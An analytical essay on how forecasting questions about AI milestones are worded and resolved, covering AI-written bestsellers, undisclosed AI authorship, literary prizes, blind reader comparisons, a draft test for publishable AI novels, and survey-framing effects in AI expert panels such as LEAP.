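Someone has to read a novel to judge it, whereas engineers can test a program by running it and Lean can check a proof that nobody has read. Readers also disagree. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 516 college-educated people which of two short passages was better written, one by a person and the other by an ordinary chatbot. Agreement among these readers was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Among another 28 readers, all trained at leading American writing programmes, it was 0.41.

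A question writer can avoid relying on readers' opinions by counting sales, but sales also depend on the author's fame and the publisher's marketing. Any test of fiction can therefore give a false yes, when an AI passes without being able to write a good novel, or a false no, when an AI that can write one does not pass.

### A place on the bestseller list

The usual proxy is the *New York Times* bestseller list, because anyone can look it up. A question based on it could wrongly resolve yes if a celebrity or technology company sold a dull book as a curiosity, or if a human rewrote most of the AI's text. It's even easier to imagine the question wrongly resolving no, since most good novels never reach the list.

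A Stanford class handout (2025) invites students to revise the claim that a novel "written by an AI" will make the list by 2028. The phrase "written by an AI" needs the most revision. One Astral Codex Ten reader, answering a similar question about an AI-created song, gave estimates from about 5% to 80%, depending on how much of the song the AI had to create.

The oldest forecasts come from surveys that ask AI researchers when AI will be able to write a novel or short story good enough to make the *New York Times* best-seller list. Zhang and colleagues report that the researchers surveyed in 2019 gave this a 50% chance by 2034, whereas those surveyed in 2016 had said 2059. They suggest that advances in language models may explain the change. But the dates also depend on how one combines the answers. The original report of the 2016 survey gave 2049, and a table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass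 Darkly* lists 2046.

The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and 32 tasks, so if each person answered about four, as in a later survey, its date for the novel rests on only about 44 answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey with about 250 answers per task. Respondents to that survey expected six tasks to take more than ten years, and the novel was not among them, so their 50% date for it was 2033 or earlier.

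The survey questions are about when a task will be "feasible". Grace and colleagues told respondents that this means one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The answer can therefore be yes even if no such book has been written or sold. This avoids false noes caused by bad luck or poor marketing, but it also means that nobody can settle the question by checking the bestseller list. "Good enough" is also an odd standard for making the list, because the list ranks books by sales.

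Metaculus has two questions about when an AI-written book will actually appear on the New York Times list. The forecast for *Will a book written by a language model make the NY Times*, which covers listings before 2030, was 65% in December 2024, with 266 forecasters, and fell to 52% in 2025. *When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times* (2022) is about the date of the first listing. In July 2025 its median was March 2029, with half of the probability between November 2026 and March 2034. The median later moved to October 2029, which implies slightly more than a 50% chance before 2030, close to the 52% on the first question.

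### Whose name is on the cover

An autonomous AI agent called Terminator2 wrote the most detailed of the bestseller questions, Manifold's *Will an AI agent write a New York Times bestselling book*, which has a deadline of the end of 2028. The cover or title page must credit an AI as author or primary co-author. Any of the newspaper's bestseller lists counts, including non-fiction, and a human may edit or collaborate. A book that an AI ghost-wrote for a credited human does not count. The market probability was 34% in April 2026, but only two traders had taken part, so it is weak evidence of what forecasters think.

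The credit rule is easy to check, but it can give the wrong result when a book's credits are false. The question could resolve yes if a person wrote a book alone and named a chatbot as co-author on the cover, and it would resolve no if an AI wrote an outstanding novel that a human published as their own.

The probability of a yes also depends on both the chance that an AI-written book reaches the list and the chance that its publisher credits the AI, which can move in opposite directions. If the chance of a listing is 30% and the chance of credit is 40%, the chance of a yes is 12%. If AI improves until a listing is 90% likely, but public hostility cuts the chance of credit to 10%, the chance of a yes falls to 9%. A forecaster who saw only that fall might conclude that AI had become worse at writing.

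An earlier Manifold market had a similar weakness. It asked whether a book claimed to be written by an AI would make the bestseller list before the end of 2025, and it required a "serious claim" of AI authorship. It attracted 77 traders and resolved no. That result is evidence about what publishers were willing to advertise, but it doesn't rule out a 2025 bestseller that an AI wrote under a human name.

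| Question | Forecast or result | What must happen | AI-written book under a human name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' survey, 2023 | 50% by 2033 or earlier | A leading lab could produce such a book within a year | Irrelevant, since nobody has to publish |
| Metaculus, before 2030 | 65% (December 2024), 52% (2025) | A language model's book makes the list | Should count, if the truth comes out |
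| Manifold, AI credited by end of 2028 | 34% (April 2026) | A listed book credits an AI as author or primary co-author | Does not count |
| Manifold, "claimed" by end of 2025 | Resolved no | A listed book makes a serious claim of AI authorship | Does not count without the claim |
| Manifold, "passable novel" before 2028 | 75% (April 2026) | An AI is able to write one | Irrelevant |
| Manifold, "Big Five" novel by 2028 | 95% (April 2026) | A novel from a major publisher "turns out" to be an AI's work | Counts after exposure |

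The "passable novel" market does not depend on sales, but "passable" could mean grammatical, readable or worth paying for. A related Manifold market was on whether an AI could produce a full "high-quality" novel from a prompt in 2028. Its price was 49% even though it allowed more time, so traders evidently thought the adjective mattered.

The gap between 95% and 34% is more striking. It exists partly because getting a novel accepted by one of the five biggest English-language publishers is easier than getting it onto the bestseller list. But traders also seem to have expected authors to use AI without disclosing it.

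### Why authors keep quiet

Coral Hart, a romance writer who uses chatbots, advises other authors not to disclose their use of AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). She has produced 370 novels under 21 pen names. Amazon requires authors who publish through its Kindle service to report AI use, but authors have a reason not to comply, so a forecaster can't learn much from these reports.

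The consequences for writers found or even suspected to have used AI became much more severe in 2026. The German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition of Thélyson Orélien's novel over undisclosed AI use. His Canadian publisher, Boréal, had already dropped him after an outside review reportedly found traces of AI in the metadata of his working files, according to *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a list of prizes and disputes. Boréal said it still did not know how much AI he had used. Dancey-Downs notes in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* that Orélien says he used AI for research but not for writing.

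In July 2026 Jerry Falade, a chemistry student in Dallas, lost a two-book deal reportedly worth $2.4 million. Fourteen publishers had taken part in the auction for his crime novel. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) reports that his agents withdrew the book because they could no longer substantiate what he had told them about AI. Nobody involved has said that a machine wrote the book. Falade says the story and the voice are his own, and offers time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages as evidence.

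Kathryn O'Connor Mertens lost her agent in November over her debut, *Wild Horse Country*, which had already sold in several countries. In a letter that Schmidt reprinted on Substack, the agent acknowledged eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes but still saw a "significant question-mark" over the novel. O'Connor Mertens denies using AI, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

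Similar evidence cleared Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, the Zimbabwean winner of the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing, after the AI detector Pangram flagged almost all of his short story and *The Atlantic* published the result. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that investigators spent a month interviewing the people involved and comparing drafts and timestamps. They established that he had spent 27 hours on the story, and he kept the prize.

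These cases are a problem for any question that asks whether a book "turns out" to be an AI's work. A resolver who accepts a publisher's decision as proof can wrongly resolve the question as yes because the publisher was nervous, while one who waits for a confession will never count most AI-written books.

Detectors don't solve this. In an experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, Pangram never flagged a passage by a human and caught 97% of passages from ordinary chatbots, but it caught only 3% of those from models fine-tuned, or trained further, on a single author's books. A detector may therefore be most useful against people who don't try to evade it. A flag is also weak proof. Investigators cleared Kundizeza, and the Authors Guild warns against accusing a writer on a detector's result alone.

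### Acceptance by an unsuspecting publisher

A publisher's decision to buy a novel without knowing who wrote it seems a much better test of quality than sales, because the publisher has read the book, compared it with many others and risked money on it. Fourteen bidders for a novel provably written by an AI would be stronger evidence than any benchmark.

The question has to define "publisher", because anyone can self-publish. *'They're likely to get squeezed'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study that found thousands of self-published books on Amazon whose text was at least half AI-generated. Hart's sales come from this market. She told the *Guardian* that the Kindle algorithm favours authors who release a book at least once a month (quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions*, 2026). Her sales may therefore depend as much on speed as on quality.

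A false yes could also occur if a person did the hard part, such as rewriting the AI's draft many times or using an established name to get the manuscript read. False noes are likely because publishers turn down plenty of competent novels that don't suit their lists. A publisher might also turn down an AI's novel it loved because American copyright law doesn't protect machine-made text without enough human authorship, so anybody could copy it.

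This test is also hard to run honestly. O'Connor Mertens's agency had a contract clause against AI, and other agencies may have one too. For the question to resolve yes, someone must conceal the AI's role, perhaps breach a contract, and then publicly admit using AI. Authors who only want the money have good reason not to admit it.

As with theorems, the question needs a rule about what people may say to the system. Manifold's *By the end of 2028 will AI be able to write*, a question about whether AI can write an original article and get it into a prestigious philosophy journal, has a sensible one. A person may tell the AI to write a paper that meets the criteria, but may not offer help, suggestions or commentary on how to write it.

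### Literary prizes

Prizes have judges who compare many works, sometimes without knowing who wrote them, but the standard for winning varies widely. In 2023 Shen Yang, a Chinese academic, won second prize in a science-fiction competition with a story whose prose, title and pen name were generated by AI over 66 rounds of prompting. The organiser had invited him to enter and did not tell the judges that AI was involved. According to *Award-Winning AI Literature*, 18 stories shared second prize and 90 of roughly 200 entries won something, so an entry picked at random had about a 45% chance of an award.

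The amount of AI in a prize-winner varies just as widely. Rie Kudan's *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, which won Japan's Akutagawa Prize, has about one page of ChatGPT-related text in its 143 pages. *Genome Tower* won the grand prize in the 2026 Hoshi award for short stories, and the only use of AI its author disclosed seems to have been inventing the name of a disease. The organisers still counted it as AI-assisted. Either work would be enough to resolve a question about an "AI-assisted" prize-winner as yes.

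The Hoshi organisers counted 491 partly AI-created stories among 2,107 entries, or 23%, and said that three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. If each winner had a 23% chance of having used AI, three or more of the four would have done so only about 4% of the time. This is mild evidence that AI helped. It could equally mean that better writers were more willing to experiment, and the case of the invented disease shows that even slight use of AI can count.

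The most relevant winner is a much longer work, a Japanese web novel about a hero with a talent for tidying up. It won both the grand prize and the readers' choice award at the 2025 AlphaPolis fantasy awards. Its author said that generative AI had produced a large majority of it. AlphaPolis then cancelled the print edition and the manga adaptation, and changed its rules. The awards are evidence that AI can produce long fiction that judges and ordinary readers like, at least in popular fantasy. But the author also contributed to the novel, and nobody has measured how much.

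Rules like the new ones at AlphaPolis make false noes more common, because an entrant who is honest about using AI can no longer win. France's new Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, by contrast, is for fiction by language models, and Dancey-Downs reports that entrants must submit their prompts and describe their process. That makes it a much better source for a forecasting question about authorship, but it is a weak test of quality because the AI books compete only with each other.

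### Blind comparison

A blind comparison removes the effect of the author's fame and the reader's prejudice against machines. In one of the most careful, by Chakrabarty and colleagues, writers trained at top American programmes and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Experts and general readers then chose between a human passage and an AI passage, shown side by side in random order, and made 10,920 judgments in all.

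In one version of the comparison, the researchers gave the models instructions and examples. In the other, they fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

| Judges of writing quality | AI with instructions only | AI after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers choose the AI | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers choose the AI | about 57% | 70% |

The paper gives percentages for fine-tuned models, but for the others it reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The experts' ratio of 0.13 is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. With two options, these odds are inverses, so 0.13 is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage. Those odds are therefore 0.36, which means the experts chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. They clearly preferred the human passages, but by less than a ratio of 0.13 suggests.

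Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference at a median cost of $81 per author, so a question that specifies only "an AI system" would have had opposite answers in the same study. The choice of judges matters almost as much. General readers preferred the AI even without fine-tuning, so a question about whether "readers" will prefer AI fiction has to specify which readers.

There are three reasons to be cautious about the 58%. The 95% interval for the experts runs from about 52% to 63%, so the preference may be slight. The human writers were imitating another author, which is not how they would normally try to write well, while the model had been given everything that author had published. Readers can also prefer one passage to another without thinking either is worth publishing.

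### From passages to whole books

A 450-word passage is about 1/200 of a 90,000-word novel. Short passages isolate the voice and quality that a writer must sustain in a longer work, as Chakrabarty and colleagues argue, but sustaining them is a separate skill. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of contradicting something earlier in the book each time it writes 450 words. Although 99% of its passages would introduce no contradiction, 87% of its novels would contain at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

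*AutoFiction*, a project from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tests full-length books. Its open platform hosts 41 AI-generated books in various genres. Readers leave reviews, comment on chapters and mark individual paragraphs, and the platform records how long they read. Readers found interesting ideas and descriptions, but the novels often repeated concepts, included distracting details and had weak dialogue. Many also became incoherent over long stretches. These early results come from readers who knew they were reading AI fiction, with no human novels mixed in, so they are better evidence of the kinds of problems that occur than of their frequency.

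Individual writers have been more positive. In *Can You Vibe-Code a Novel?* (2025), a novelist who normally answers no to that question describes producing about 50,000 words of fiction with AI. By the end, his answer was "a meandering yes". Wilkins (2026) reports in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year* that Hart now drafts a whole book "in one sequence". She uses ChatGPT for dialogue and Grok for sex scenes, so "an AI" may also mean several systems with a person choosing between them.

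Length is therefore no longer the obstacle it was when Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that models could not manage long narratives. It is still unclear whether models can write a whole book that is good, and no large blind study has tested complete novels.

### One judge's verdict

A single judge is cheap and can at least finish the book. A judge who dislikes the genre may cause a false no, but a badly chosen pass rule can cause a false yes just as easily. Manifold's "When will I mistake an AI-generated short story for a story from the *New Yorker*" requires only one mistake in five tries. If the judge has to pick the human story from each pair and guesses at random, the AI passes 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Even a judge who is right nine times in ten will make at least one mistake in 41% of such tests.

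Adding judges helps, but the organiser can still strongly influence the result. In Manifold's *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, the author warned traders about noise in the judging and promised to stop trading before running the experiment. One trader replied that if the author also picked the human texts for comparison, they could easily bias the test in the AI's favour. Choosing those texts at random would address that objection.

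### A draft for publishable fiction

If judges compared AI novels with published ones, an AI that wrote exactly as well as published novelists would win half the comparisons, but so would any AI whose judges chose at random. The draft below therefore has editors judge whether each book is publishable, and it uses rejected manuscripts to check whether the editors are too generous.

Will an AI system be able to write publishable novels by 31 December 2028 (UTC)? This question tests whether AI can write whole novels that editors would want to buy if copyright and publicity were no concern. The organisers name one public system by the deadline and give it 12 premises of up to 300 words that novelists wrote for the test. The system writes one novel of 80,000 to 120,000 words for each premise. It may plan, revise and discard drafts on its own. People may fix the formatting, but may not edit the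 text, comment on it or choose among drafts. A text search must find no substantial copying from earlier books. The organisers add 12 manuscripts of similar length, drawn at random from a collection that literary agents rejected before November 2022. Three fiction editors read each manuscript to the end, without knowing its origin, and say whether they would recommend buying it. A manuscript succeeds if at least two of its three editors say yes. The question resolves yes if at least 10 of the 12 AI novels succeed, and no otherwise. The administrators annul the question if more than four of the rejected manuscripts succeed, or if the organisers have not published the results by 31 December 2029.

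The date for the rejected manuscripts is just before ChatGPT's release, so people almost certainly wrote them. More recent manuscripts might contain undisclosed AI text.

If every editor tossed a coin, each manuscript would have a 50% chance of success. The AI would reach the pass mark of 10 out of 12 in 79 of the 4,096 equally likely outcomes, or 1.9% of the time. With a pass mark of 8, it would succeed 19% of the time. The administrators would annul the question if more than four of the rejected manuscripts passed, which would happen 81% of the time. The question would therefore resolve yes by luck about 0.4% of the time (0.019 × 0.19) and no 19% of the time.

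The rejected manuscripts matter even more if the editors are polite. Suppose they say yes to 70% of manuscripts, regardless of quality. The AI would reach 10 of 12 about half the time, but so many rejected manuscripts would also succeed that the question would resolve yes only about once in 2,000 tests.

The ban on choosing among drafts is just as important. If 20% of a system's novels would succeed, a person with perfect taste choosing from ten drafts would find a successful one 89% of the time, and the test would then measure the person's taste. The system is allowed to choose among its own drafts, since judging them is part of writing.

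A pass mark of 10 is demanding. A system whose novels each appeal to 80% of editors would reach it 88% of the time, but one whose novels each appeal to 70% would reach it only half the time. Many published novels probably appealed to fewer than 70% of editors before someone bought them. Before opening the question, the organisers should try the same procedure on a few little-known published novels, and lower the mark if those rarely win two votes out of three.

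The reading would take about 480 hours, assuming 72 readings of 100,000 words at 250 words a minute. That is affordable, but keeping the reading blind may be harder than paying for it. After the scandals of 2026, an editor who notices a familiar chatbot phrase early in a manuscript may vote no out of suspicion. The organisers can ask the editors afterwards which manuscripts they thought an AI had written. If the editors rejected those and liked the rest, a no might mean only that the system had failed to hide its origin.

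## How wording and deadline change the probability

The draft question about novels is well over 200 words long, and most of those words affect what a forecaster is predicting. A ban on human editing should lower the probability of a yes, and a later deadline should raise it. A forecaster can calculate roughly how large these effects are. But in surveys of AI researchers, answers have also shifted by decades when the wording of a question changed and its meaning hardly did.

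### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and used two versions of a question about when machines would outperform people at everything. One version, which 1,714 people answered, was about when unaided machines could accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The other, which 774 answered, was about when they could do the same for every *occupation*. Both versions excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

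| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023, the forecast date for machines doing every job was 69 years later than the date for every task. It should be no later, because jobs consist of tasks and machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. By comparison, the tasks date moved only 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the last two surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had already reported a gap between the two dates in the first survey, of 352 researchers.

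The 2023 answers also contain a smaller contradiction. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium problem, within 27 years, but a 50% chance of doing every task within 24. Only about 250 people answered the question about mathematics, so chance might explain this three-year difference, though not the 69-year one.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the tasks version told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents to the occupations version may have allowed for a disaster, though the allowance would have to be very large to explain the gap. The occupations version also followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to become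 automatable. Someone who has just thought of such a job will probably give a later date for all jobs.

In the preprint, Grace and colleagues added two possible misreadings. People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may imagine employers adopting the machines, despite the instruction not to. The jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated are mild evidence against the first explanation, because the largest groups were computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, and the sciences, with 77.

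A misreading by a minority could produce most of the gap, because the researchers average everyone's probability curves. Suppose all respondents would give machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 24 years, at a constant yearly rate, but 45% of them read the occupations version as requiring something they think will never happen. The average then reaches 50% only when the other respondents reach 91%, which takes 83 years. Yet the date for a 10% chance is only about three years later. The real answers follow a similar pattern, with the two versions ten years apart at 10% (2027 and 2037) and 69 years apart at 50%. So most respondents' views quite possibly differed much less between the versions than the headline dates suggest.

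### A probability or a year

The same survey compared date questions with deadline questions. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

For the tasks milestone, half the sample was asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and the other half was asked how probable the milestone was within a given number of years. Forecasts reached 50% after 17 years in the first half and after 34 in the second. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. The published date of 2047 gives both halves equal weight, so it falls between their separate dates of 2040 and 2057.

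When a survey's headline date is used to answer a deadline question, the result can depend on the format of the survey question. If the yearly chance is constant, a 50% chance within 17 years means a 33% chance within ten, while a 50% chance within 34 years means only 18%. The lower figure is based on answers given in the deadline format, but that doesn't make it more accurate, and Grace and colleagues do not know which format is better.

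The list of years may be a hint. A respondent who sees "50 years" may take it as a sensible timescale and be reluctant to answer 99% for any date. Someone asked for a year gets no such hint. An experiment could test this by giving some people 5, 10 and 20 years instead. If their 50% dates were earlier, the list would be partly responsible.

The units in which people answer can also change the probability they give. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a critique posted on a forum, cites a 2023 survey by the Institute about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they gave odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. One of the Institute's researchers replied that this is a problem with measuring very low probabilities. The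 distinction is fair, because few people have a feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, and most questions about AI milestones don't involve probabilities that low.

Different wording doesn't always produce different answers. Grace and colleagues asked three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. The only way to find out whether a phrase changes the answers is to give different versions to randomly assigned groups.

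### What each extra condition costs

Adding a condition can never make a yes more likely. How much it lowers the probability depends on how likely the new condition is once the others have been met:

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*).

If each condition in a question has an 80% chance of being met and the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting all of them falls quickly as the list grows. But conditions in AI questions often share a cause, such as the pace of AI progress. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each condition has a 95% chance of being met if it is fast and 65% if it is slow. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but they now tend to be met or missed together.

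| Number of conditions | All met, if independent | All met, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 66% |
| 4 | 41% | 50% |
| 8 | 17% | 35% |

If each condition had an 80% chance of being met and the conditions were perfectly correlated, the chance of meeting all of them would stay at 80% however many there were. A forecaster who multiplies the separate probabilities will therefore usually underestimate the chance of meeting a long list of technical requirements.

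An early deadline can make a question's other conditions harder to meet. Suppose a question requires AI to solve a famous problem by 2027 without human help. The earliest solutions are the most likely to need a mathematician's guidance, so a smaller share of solutions will be unaided among those found by 2027 than among all solutions, early or late. If a forecaster puts the chance of a solution by 2027 at 30% and expects a fifth of solutions by then to be unaided, the probability is 6%. Using the share for all solutions instead, say half, would give 15%, which is too high.

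The conditions in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) include an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will help to solve one of the problems by some date. If they expect half of those solutions to be independent, and a journal to publish 80% of the independent ones in time, their probability for the full question is 24%. A reader who compares that 24% with another forecaster's 60% for the broader question might think the two disagree about AI's mathematical ability, even if they agree on every estimate.

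A question that uses the word "every" can require many conditions to hold at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, for example, requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If there were 100 such occupations and AI had an independent 99% chance of qualifying in each, it would have only a 37% chance of qualifying in all of them. In practice the chances are far from independent, since a single missing ability, such as learning on the job, could disqualify AI from dozens of occupations. The probability of qualifying in all 100 is therefore somewhere between 37% and 99%, and forecasters who agree about a typical occupation can give very different probabilities that AI will meet the whole definition.

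In a 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would collectively be better than the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The 2016 and 2023 surveys used a stricter definition, "every task". If the last tenth of tasks is by far the hardest, as many people expect, machines could meet the two definitions decades apart, so a change in the forecast date from one survey to the next may not reflect a change of opinion.

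Adding an alternative with "or" raises the probability of a yes. A question about whether AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" a problem resolves yes whenever AI solves it alone, and also in many cases where AI substantially helps people solve it.

### When a share of votes became a chance

LEAP's designers wanted forecasts they could score. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the panel began with 339 experts, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Panellists can win prizes for accurate forecasts, so the designers need a way to settle as many questions as possible. They prefer to use published data or independent research. When neither exists, they plan to ask the panellists for their best estimate of the true value on the resolution date.

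A question in the first round, in 2025, was about the overall pace of AI progress, which no public record measures. It described three scenarios for the end of 2030, each several paragraphs long. All three abilities in this report appear in them:

| Scenario | Research | Work that takes people days | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI rarely finds new and workable solutions to difficult problems | AI can do about half of freelance software jobs that take 8 hours | Need heavy human rewriting |
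| Moderate | Autonomous laboratories make rapid but not revolutionary advances | AI can do almost all such jobs of up to five days | Mainstream publishers could release them after normal editing |
| Rapid | AI turns years of research into days, weeks or months | No human freelancer can outperform AI | Of Pulitzer or Booker Prize calibre |

LEAP then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 as the best match for the level of progress. On average, the experts said 23% would choose "rapid" and 28% "slow". The Institute first reported the 23% as the *chance* of rapid progress.

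These are different quantities. Let *q* be a forecaster's probability that progress will be rapid. Let *a* be the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" in that case, and *b* the share who would choose it otherwise. The share to expect is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

This equals *q* if the panel will be unanimous and correct, so that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Otherwise the two usually differ, as these readings of the same 23% show:

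| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if not | Chance of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |

Even with a unanimous panel, the question is easy to answer wrongly. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance thinks the most likely result is that nobody will choose "rapid", and might reasonably write 0%. But LEAP scores single-number answers by their squared error, which makes 23% the best answer. Because the share choosing "rapid" would be either 0 or 1, the calculation is the same as for the Brier score. Few people work through a scoring rule during a survey, least of all members of the public, who also answered this question.

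*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* uses a volcano to show that the expected share of experts who will say something happened differs from the probability that it happens. If a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted, the sensible answers are close to 0% and 100%. A forecaster might answer 100% if they think an eruption is 51% likely, and 0% if they think it is 49% likely. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. If the panel were certain to split 23%, 49% and 28%, "rapid" would have no chance of being the most popular choice.

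The critic also objected that the report sometimes left out the words "best matching", which implied that the world would have to resemble the rapid scenario closely. The slow scenario, too, already included a lot of progress, such as household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. The critic argued that with no option for stagnation, respondents might take substantial progress for granted and adjust from there.

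One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, agreed that the results should include the words "best matching" but argued that those words already covered worlds with less progress than the slow scenario. Some respondents had even thought that the slow scenario had already arrived. The author defended presenting the results as probabilities, and also defended using a future panel's verdict, because it lets LEAP reward accuracy on a question that has no objective answer. The author added that other questions in the survey covered a wider range of outcomes.

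Asking about the panel's verdict is reasonable because forecasts need to be scored, but a predicted share of panellists shouldn't be called a probability. The Institute eventually agreed, and by 2 December 2025 it had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. The new wording corrects the description, but we still can't tell what each respondent meant. Some probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, and others probably predicted a vote.

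The complaint that the slow scenario is too ambitious is harder to judge. On research, at least, it no longer looks too ambitious, since AI's proofs in the autumn of 2026 went well beyond it. But the choice of scenarios can influence forecasters even when the slowest one turns out to be too slow. LEAP could test this by giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario with almost no progress. The author said that LEAP was already testing framing, though not necessarily in this way.

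Another 23% in the LEAP report, easily confused with this one, is the share of experts whose median forecast had AI scoring at least 90% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems. That isn't a probability either. If every expert had put the chance of such a score at 45%, the share would have been zero.

LEAP's 2026 question about AGI avoids the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the question asked for the probability that more than half the panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and that the median answer was 80%. That answer is a probability because the panel's verdict is a yes or a no. But it is the probability that the panel will agree, which can differ from the probability that AGI will exist. A forecaster who expects AGI by 2090 but thinks the panel will argue about the definition until 2110 should give a low answer.

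### Moving a forecast to another deadline

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP's second round collected forecasts of the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by three dates. The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was almost identical.

The panel disagreed partly over the meaning of "substantially assist". AI counts as having substantially assisted if most of a group of five specialist mathematicians agree that its part of the solution was original, important and probably impossible without it. People with high forecasts tended to read the phrase broadly, so that any real acceleration of the work would count, while those with low forecasts read it more strictly.

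To compare forecasts with different deadlines, it helps to convert them into a yearly chance. If the chance is *r* in each year that the problems remain unsolved, the chance of a solution within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

For the total probability to reach 20% in the five and a third years or so from the start of September 2025 to the end of 2030, the yearly chance *r* must be about 4.1%. Keeping the same rate until the end of 2040 gives 47%. The median expert said 60%, so the panel seems to have expected the yearly chance to rise. A chance that starts at about 3.5% a year and grows to about 9% by 2040 would fit both answers.

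A quarter of experts gave a probability of 10% or less for 2030, and a quarter gave 50% or more. The table extends the 10% and 50% forecasts to 2040 in two ways, at a constant yearly rate and by adding the same number of percentage points every year.

| Expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2040, constant rate | By 2040, straight line | By 2040, actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 10% | 26% | 29% | 30% |
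| Median | 20% | 47% | 58% | 60% |
| Upper quartile | 50% | 86% | Over 100% | 81% |

The straight line closely fits the lower quartile and the median. It cannot fit the upper quartile, where the actual answer is below even what a constant rate would give. Experts near the median may have expected AI to speed up mathematics in the 2030s, or they may just have drawn a straight line. LEAP's survey lets people enter forecasts by dragging points on a chart, which could encourage straight lines. The quartiles for 2030 and 2040 may also come from different people, so these figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

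A forecast that rises in a straight line implies a rising yearly chance that the event happens if it hasn't already, even though the line can look cautious. If the forecast goes from 20% to 60% over ten years, the chance that the event hasn't happened falls by half, from 80% to 40%, which takes a yearly chance of 6.7%. The same 40-point rise over the next ten years would take the forecast to 100%, making the event certain by the end.

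A constant rate suits events that don't depend on earlier progress, such as lightning striking a particular building. But AI systems improve from year to year, and a problem one model can't solve may be easy for its successor, so the yearly chance of a solution can jump. A constant rate also implies that a solution will eventually arrive, whereas one of LEAP's experts thought 60% might be a "hard limit" on the chance that any of the problems could be solved at all. With that ceiling and a 20% chance by 2030, the constant-rate method gives 41% by 2040 instead of 47%.

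The constant rate is still a useful check on a forecast revised over time. If the event hasn't happened, a 20% forecast for the end of 2030 should fall to 17% after a year, and to 4% when only a year is left. A falling forecast may therefore mean only that time has passed. A forecaster who still says 20% at the end of 2028 has become more optimistic, because 20% now implies a yearly chance of 10.6%.

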